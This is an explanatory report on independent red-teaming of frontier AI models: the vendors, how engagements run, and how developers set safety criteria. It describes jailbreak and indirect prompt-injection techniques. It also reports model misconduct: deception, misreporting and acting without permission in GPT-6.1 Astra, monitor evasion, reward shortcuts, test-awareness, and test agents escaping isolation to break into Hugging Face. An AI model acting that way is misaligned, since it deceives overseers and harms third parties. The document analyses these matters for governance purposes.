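# Independent red-teaming of frontier AI models: who should set the criteria

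## What is red-teaming of an AI model, and who sells it?

Red-teaming an AI model means testing it as an adversary would, by looking for ways to make it fail. People do this themselves or write programs to do it. A red-teamer may try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or may hide an instruction in a web page to see whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) follows it. Red-teaming matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of this testing in-house, but they also bring in outsiders, and a small industry has grown to meet that demand.

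### Evaluation, safeguard, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections work. Evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, uses the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how much a model knows about practical laboratory work with viruses.

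A safeguard is a measure to prevent harm from a model. For example, if a model turns out to be skilled at biology or hacking, its developer may train it to decline certain requests from the general public, or add a filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model.

Red-teaming evaluates an AI model by attacking it. When the model refuses a request, the tester rephrases it, spreads it over several turns of conversation or presents it as fiction, and continues until the safeguard fails or time runs out.

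An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor would check the developer's internal records to see whether it kept that promise each time.

The industry uses the term more loosely than these definitions do, and its meaning varies by company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red-teaming" narrowly, to mean stress-testing particular safeguards and producing data for new evaluations. OpenAI divides the rest of its outside testing into three categories. In an "independent evaluation", an outside team applies its own methods to one area of risk. In a "methodology review", outsiders examine how OpenAI ran its own tests. In "subject-matter expert probing", specialists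 try out scenarios from their own field. For example, OpenAI asked a panel to work through biological scenarios they had devised themselves and to score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. News reports and vendors tend to call all of this red-teaming.

### Where the practice came from

Armies and computer security teams used red teams long before AI developers did. A red team is a dedicated group that plays the enemy and searches for problems in a plan, an organisation or a technical system. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces this history and draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. It stresses that military and security red teams examine people, routines and circumstances as well as equipment, because they assume that failures come from all of these. The US Army has issued its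 red-teaming manual as both the *Red Team Handbook* and the *Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*.

In computer security, red-teaming most resembles the penetration test, in which a client hires hackers to break into its own systems under agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports two differences raised at a workshop in October 2024. Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester who was then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that penetration testers have settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that he knew of no procedure for flaws in AI models beyond writing a research paper and posting it online. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, added that AI systems are probabilistic. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it fully on the next, so one failed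 attack proves little.

When developers adopted the term, its meaning narrowed in one respect but widened to cover more kinds of failure. "Attack" sometimes still means what a criminal would do, such as gaining unauthorised access, but it can also mean any attempt to push a model into error, bias, abuse or unreliability. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which his successor revoked in 2025, defined AI red-teaming broadly, as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Those flaws included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour.

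Red-teaming of generative AI has narrowed mostly to prompting, in which the tester types a request, reads the reply, and adapts the next request to it. Practitioners who had done red-teaming in other fields told Singh and colleagues that this leaves out much of what those fields had learned. Singh and colleagues accept that prompting is valuable but want testers to also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. When a developer says that outsiders red-teamed its model, it may mean a few days of typed prompts or a search through the monitors, permissions and staff procedures around the model, which provide very different amounts of evidence of safety.

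### How an engagement runs

A developer may hire a firm to attack a model before releasing it. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which give the developer's terms. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page from the commercial red-teaming firm Gray Swan, describes specifically what a client gets, though its claims about the firm's quality are advertising.

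The work begins with a contract and a non-disclosure agreement. In OpenAI's excerpts from these agreements, confidential information includes the unreleased model, its outputs, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The tester may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or as free or subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result.

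Next the two sides agree on the scope. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming (covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not set), deception, planning for laboratory work and offensive hacking. Gray Swan offers challenges built around the client's "priority risk areas" and an attacking program that it adapts to the client's policies for the model. It then measures how much effort an attacker needs to produce behaviour outside those policies. If an attack counts as successful only when the model breaks its developer's policy, the results will leave out harmful answers that the policy allows.

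By default, OpenAI gives testers the version of a model it intends to release. For tests that require more access, OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints (versions saved during development), versions with fewer safeguards, and "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. Testers in biology and cybersecurity have worked with safeguards on and off. They need both to learn what the model can do and how much of that an attacker can still reach when safeguards are on. Testers learn little from a refusal if the model had no dangerous knowledge to withhold. Some testers have also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

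The attacks come from people and from software. Gray Swan runs public competitions that it says have drawn more than 15,000 participants. It trains a language model on the participants' strategies and uses it to attack the client's model. For private work, it picks top performers from the competitions. Their methods include long conversations that build up to a forbidden request in small steps, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page. The firm can repeat the same attacks on successive checkpoints or different arrangements of safeguards and compare the scores.

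The client then receives transcripts that its own staff can reproduce, an assessment of each failure's severity, and the raw data on all attempts. The developer's engineers may retrain the model, tighten a filter or restrict a tool, and the testers can then try again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that this cycle of testing and fixes comes before the decision on release.

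The developer decides how far to act on the findings. OpenAI's 2025 release of its gpt-oss models is an unusually well-documented case, although outsiders reviewed the methodology rather than attacking the models. Because anyone can download and alter these open-weight models, OpenAI trained a version for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method. In response, OpenAI changed its training procedure, published a record of the recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

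The public mostly sees the system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model. OpenAI includes summaries of outside tests in its system cards, and Gray Swan advertises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" (another name for a system card). Some testers also publish their own reports, subject to OpenAI's review. The nonprofit METR and the security firm Irregular did so for GPT-5, and Apollo Research did so for the earlier model o1. Without such a report, a reader has only the developer's summary, and NPR found that system cards can include very little about how testers reached their results.

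### The suppliers

Nonprofits have done much of the best-known outside testing. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations. Her departure led to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which began as a project of another nonprofit and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. SecureBio focuses on biology. Transluce, a self-described nonprofit AI lab, mainly builds tools that others use to test models and monitor agents. It says developers have used them in work on frontier models such as Claude 4.

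Apollo Research, known for its tests of scheming, is often grouped with nonprofit evaluators, but it is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It said that demand was growing and that it expected a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. Investors provided seed money for a separate product arm, which is starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance and some of its research. Apollo plans to enlarge its board and reserve two seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

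That places Apollo among the commercial specialists, which do several kinds of work. Gray Swan sells both attacks on models and training that makes open-weight models harder to misuse. Irregular tests offensive cyber skills. Vals AI builds benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) for particular industries, so it is more an evaluator than a red-teamer. Other firms make testing software for the much larger number of businesses that use AI models without training any. Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, according to Otto (2026), *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. Promptfoo offers open-source tools for the same purpose. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use them, according to an OpenAI announcement that Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) cites.

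Consultancies began working on frontier models later. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would be embedded in the company as evaluators, with nearly the same access as employees. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly. Adelard, a British systems assurance consultancy, comes from an older tradition of safety work. Its co-founder Robin Bloomfield has experience in nuclear safety and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government.

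The remaining testers are government institutes, namely Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. They test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and that November the two institutes released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

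### The size of the trade

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes legislation on independent verification of AI, told NPR in autumn 2026 that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Their finances are only partly public. The table gives dated figures for five of them, including Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks the industry but does not sell red-teaming. Epoch AI's *Funders* is the source for its grant, and RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) is the source for Promptfoo's valuation.

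| Date | Organisation | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | METR | 20 employees | TIME |
| 2025 | Promptfoo | $18.4 million funding round, at a valuation of about $85.5 million | RTTNews |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI announces its purchase; price undisclosed | Infosecurity Magazine |
| August 2026 | METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months, against $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | CNBC |
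| August 2026 | Vals AI | $40 million funding round; staff up from 8 to roughly 30 in 2026 | CNBC |
| October 2026 | METR | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | CNBC |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | $22.7 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | The security company CrowdStrike agrees to buy it, for a reported $95 million | Otto |

These sums are gifts, investments and purchase prices, and do not show how much developers pay for tests. METR's two figures are also not fully comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Even so, evaluators were receiving money on a larger scale in 2026 than before. In July 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) described the funding of independent assessors as brittle and many of the organisations as small enough to become dependent on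 the companies they assess. A year later, OpenAI's models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face during a safety test, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators. CNBC wrote in October that the evaluators had occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months before.

The organizations that sell red-teaming remain far smaller than their clients, which have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, and good tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that his team would have had to buy details of such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A benchmark with 20 of them would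 cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a test.

One of the purchases in the table gave OpenAI ownership of Promptfoo's tools, which developers had used to compare models from several competing companies, including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI said it would keep the tools open source, so rivals and outsiders can still use them and inspect the code. But Promptfoo's staff were to join OpenAI, and people who know how to do red-teaming are scarcer than the tools.

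### Who tests, and who writes the criteria

Any test needs someone to carry it out and someone to write its criteria, which are the rules on what to test, how to measure it and what result is acceptable. At a workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Chowdhury complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". If a company brings in an outside tester to do the grading, it may still write the test itself.

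Under an agreement of February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company whose main business is supplying training data to AI developers, as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf. Developers of any size could volunteer a model and decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* says that the government creates benchmarks and independent bodies conduct the tests, but also that the institute and Scale's own research laboratory would develop the evaluations jointly, so Scale would help write the tests it runs. The subjects it mentions are mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scores in these subjects measure how capable a model is, but do not establish what level of capability is too dangerous to release.

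Commercial testers take their criteria from different sources. Gray Swan fits its attacks to the client's policies, while Dreadnode sorts the problems it finds by public standards. Otto names two public standards: a list of the ten main security risks in language-model applications from the nonprofit OWASP, and a voluntary guide to managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency. Two competent firms could attack the same model and report different numbers of failures because they count different things.

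An outsider can also write part of a criterion and leave the rest to the developer. METR devised the "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR picks the tasks and the scoring method. OpenAI has used the result to supplement the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the policy in which it sets the levels of risk that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

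## Who decides today what counts as safe?

The decision to release a model is the last of six that together make up the criteria for safety. Someone has to choose:

- which risks to test for
- what result counts as dangerous
- who runs the tests
- how much access and time the testers get
- what the public learns about the results
- what happens after a bad result.

Suppose a company hires outside biologists to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The company may still set the pass mark, give the biologists a week, publish one paragraph about their work and release the model whatever they find.

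Developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they decide what counts as safe, including which risks they test for and what they will do about them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

### Who decides inside Anthropic and OpenAI

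Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, gives most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Above them are the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can appoint some of the company's directors.

OpenAI has two frameworks, the older *Preparedness Framework* and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can also delay a major release until OpenAI has resolved safety concerns, according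 to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025).

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test, and what counts as dangerous | Chief executive and RSO propose changes to the policy; the board approves them after consulting the Trust | Executives, safety leaders and others propose changes to the governance framework; the legal department runs the process; board members oversee major changes |
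| Who tests | In-house experts, with outside testers "as appropriate"; the Trust approves outside reviewers of the company's risk reports | In-house teams; OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help |
| Access and time | Outside reviewers of a risk report see almost all of it and have 30 days to comment | The governance framework sets no minimum |
| What the public learns | A risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed | System cards and model reports that OpenAI writes |
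| What follows a bad result | Chief executive and RSO decide; the board and Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks from rivals' models | Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board committee can delay a release |

Anthropic requires an extra approval step when it argues that its own model adds little to the danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Any company in a race will be tempted to make this argument. In other cases, the chief executive and RSO approve the risk report and then tell the board and Trust.

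The two companies have chosen different risks to measure. Anthropic has thresholds for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research in sensitive fields (for now it tests only AI research). That list has no separate threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists hacking as one of three main categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. A model that is unusually good at hacking could therefore cross a named threshold at OpenAI but none at Anthropic, although Anthropic can still discuss the danger in its risk reports.

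Companies can also take risks off their lists. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a core risk in its Preparedness Framework. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Fortune (2025) that the change ignored context and showed the technology sector's "hubris". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, saying that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for regulators or deal with it through its rules for users. The framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators lists a related risk, harmful manipulation, but OpenAI still decides whether to test a model for it. The company describes its work on this risk as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release.

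### How much a threshold settles

A published threshold still leaves room for judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's top tier for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI cannot test that directly before each release, so it runs evaluations that approximate it and decides beforehand which scores would be a warning. It then makes what it calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence. This judgement can favour caution, and OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But an outsider could not work out OpenAI's decision from the scores and the framework alone.

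Anthropic used to rely more on fixed tests. It gave them up in October 2024 because they might miss new risks, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The company now says a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low, but admits that people may disagree widely about what makes such an argument good enough.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a precise rule. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what they cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was a plausible main cause. It revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors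 slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic says it excludes this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration.

That is a reasonable technical point, but by changing the definition, Anthropic also changed when it must obtain an outside review of a risk report. It has to do so only if a model has crossed this threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Anthropic also pays a third party to check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but this check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

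The companies have different deadlines for publishing changes to their frameworks. Anthropic must publish a new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI must publish any major change to its governance framework, with the reasons for it, within 30 days of making the change.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the work began as the company's models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. Most of the document dates from 2023, before such models existed, so updating it is sensible. But rewriting the limits just as its models reach them also gives OpenAI an opportunity to loosen them. The other changes it announced that day were cautious: more monitoring during development, earlier safeguards, and a two-week pause in some training.

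### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Critics of self-regulation fear that companies will weaken their rules once the rules become expensive to follow. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy (version 3.0) gives some support to this fear.

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Later versions made this promise more flexible. Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, the company would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Version 3.0 ended the commitment to keep risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

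Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development. The careful company also loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. The world could end up less safe than if the careful company had continued. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

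Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will hold back until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay if rivals are close behind and their protections are poor, which is the situation that led it to change the policy. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

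The weakness of these conditional promises is that Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply. It concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement. A company under commercial pressure could find it easy to conclude that its lead is small or that a rival's safeguards are weak.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a central safety promise without the agreement of any regulator or outside evaluator. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's models have become more dangerous. Anthropic says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so there is no known model that the old rule would have stopped and the new one let through. The same rewrite introduced the regular risk reports and the plan for outsiders to review them. Anthropic also writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant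 developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate, a conclusion that critics of self-regulation would share.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI provided evidence on the other side seven months later. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release after its own researchers raised concerns. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did badly on alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

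The decision had a commercial cost. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, which customers want. OpenAI was also about to hold its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The company said it would look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model.

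This case shows that a developer's own tests can stop a product close to its launch date, but not how reliably they will do so. OpenAI made the decision in the same month that it paused other work on its most capable models, and two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It might have decided differently without those events.

Outsiders also cannot tell what standard the model failed to meet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026) reports this in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* but gives no figure for the bar. The governance framework does not give one either. Its tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as evade a monitor, but set no limit on how often a model may misreport its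 work.

This became important when OpenAI released the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. According to the system card summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new models may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have accepted in November something close to what it had rejected in September. The quoted summary doesn't settle the question because it compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra and not with GPT-6.1.

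OpenAI now shares Anthropic's complaint about competition. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass certain levels of capability. OpenAI suggests basing those levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the first test whether people can still monitor the models. It does not want to set the limits for itself alone, but it is proposing both the measure and the first requirement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so the details of any monitoring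 requirement would matter a great deal to the company.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 news, proposed a stricter rule for training. It said developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, which aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing the framework for it.

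### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of outside testers

Developers have also written guidance for the people who test their models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how its member companies use outside assessors and identifies three purposes for doing so.

The Forum calls the first purpose confirmation. An outsider checks tests the developer has already done by rerunning them, examining their design, or reviewing the reasoning that leads from the results to the claim that the model is safe. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only an ability to solve puzzles. In a robustness assessment, outsiders test the developer's safety claims with methods they choose themselves, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff the developer lacks.

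These arrangements give outsiders very different amounts of influence over the criteria. Someone who confirms a developer's tests works within the developer's framework and may check only whether the tests met the company's internal requirements. They could correctly report that a company had applied its threshold as written, even if the threshold was far too high. But the Forum wants reviewers of a complete safety argument to be independent enough to challenge the argument's assumptions. Robustness assessments leave more to the outsider, who picks the methods, though the Forum says a company's employees can also do this work if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

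The Forum expects evaluators to document their methods, report results and limitations fully, know the relevant field, and prove that they can protect confidential material before they receive it. Developers should supply relevant documents and test results, and sometimes controlled use of the model. A team that attacks safeguards may need a model with realistic protections, a list of known weaknesses, and the policies on what the model may answer. But the Forum also advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary. This protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but it also lets the company being tested decide what the tester needs to know.

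None of this binds the member companies. The Forum says it describes current and emerging practice, since no agreed standards exist, and that outside assessments cannot replace internal ones. Developers choose whether to invite outsiders, when, and how deep the work goes. The report has no rule on publishing the findings and does not require developers to act on them.

It does advise on how much outside testing is appropriate. A limited check may be enough for a model that is far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may benefit from independent testing as well. But a developer usually relies on its own tests to judge how close the model is. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may also order less of the outside testing that could have found it.

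### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on how to report a test. It asks evaluators to begin with the claim they want to support. Finding the most that a model can do, measuring how well a safeguard resists attack, and comparing several models each need a different set-up.

Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that provides tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets the model try again after a mistake. A model may fail a long task in a simple harness and complete it in a better one. The computing limit also makes a large difference. When UK AISI raised the limit in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such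 a score as a lower bound, because the model might do better with more computing.

Evaluators should also report how they checked that a score measures what it appears to measure. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

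Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform in a scenario where high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised an alignment test. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. The model might have behaved differently if it had believed the scenario was real.

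These are good requirements, and they do not obviously favour OpenAI, because a stronger harness and a larger budget tend to make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous. Readers of an outside report would benefit from knowing how hard the testers tried and which results they threw out.

The playbook is less specific about what OpenAI owes the evaluators. The company offers advice on getting the best performance from its models, and access to their written reasoning where testers need it. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, since customers are likely to use the models that way. It does not guarantee any amount of time or access, and it does not promise to publish testers' findings or delay a release because of them. Even the details it wants in evaluation reports are subject to "security or confidentiality concerns".

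One of the playbook's examples shows how a developer's criteria can shape an outside test. UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards using a list of harmful requests that OpenAI had supplied. It found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards across many different requests. The finding was serious, and OpenAI presents the work as an example of thorough testing. But the test could not show whether the list left out other requests that the model should refuse.

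The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against what people want. OpenAI says in a footnote that it does not try to settle this because the methods need more work. Four months later, misalignment tests led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders do run such tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo. But the playbook gives them no guidance on what counts as a sound test of whether a model reports its work honestly.

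OpenAI hopes its recommendations will influence national and international standards. It also helped found the Frontier Model Forum and the newer Appia Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Appia will turn existing standards into practical criteria so that third parties can check whether companies meet them. Developers know more than anyone about how their models work, and criteria written without them could easily test the wrong things. But their involvement also means a company may help write the criteria that an outside evaluator later applies to it.

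## Why move the testing to independent organisations?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue in detail for independent audits of developers' safety and security. The audits would cover released products, models a company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such checks, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their employers would gain influence if developers agreed. That is a good reason to test their arguments against what outsiders have found in practice.

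### The developer gains from a good result

Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework", which they say has a mixed record in other industries. A developer that finds a serious fault may have to delay a product, pay for a repair or restrict sales. Its staff also make many small choices during a test, such as how long to keep attacking the model and which failures to count, and these can bias the result even if nobody lies. An outsider who gains nothing from the launch has less reason to make those choices in the product's favour.

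Defenders of in-house testing can reply that a developer also has a lot to lose from releasing a dangerous product, and that its own staff can act on a bad result at once. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests by its own researchers, who did not have to persuade anyone outside the company first.

OpenAI's record earlier that summer was worse. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced this to AI agents that were taking a hacking test and using a shared software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

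OpenAI says the leaders who handled a further alert on 5 July did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. If so, they made the mistake mainly because they misunderstood the alert, not because of a conflict of interest, and an outside team might have done the same. The incident shows that a developer can miss serious warnings about its own models, but it is weak evidence that commercial pressure was the reason.

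### Outsiders see what insiders miss

The people who build a safeguard may test mainly for what they designed it to stop. A different team brings other methods and assumptions. On these grounds, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside tests can give a fuller picture of a model's abilities and safeguards than developers may reach alone. It adds that government testers can draw on national security expertise.

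Several cases from 2025 support the argument for independent testing. In one, OpenAI gave the American institute, CAISI, early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that together could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. In September, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

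UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company responded by making engineering fixes and training its filters further. Anthropic also reported the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that got past the filters on its Claude models, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

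These faults were real, and the developers fixed them because outsiders had reported them. But the accounts come largely from the developers, which have little reason to publicise weaknesses they left unfixed. The accounts also do not compare the outsiders' findings with the number of faults in-house teams found over the same period, so they cannot show which kind of team is better at finding faults.

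In-house teams have two strong advantages. They know how the system works, and they are there every day. AISI planned one to two weeks for its quickest round of tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for its most intensive tests. Developers may change a model or its filters in that time. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. Until such monitoring exists, only the developer's own staff can test every version.

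### What METR found out about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face allows a closer comparison because the developer and an outside team both investigated it and published their findings on the same day.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards turned off, and intended each to work alone, without direct internet access.

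Some of the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

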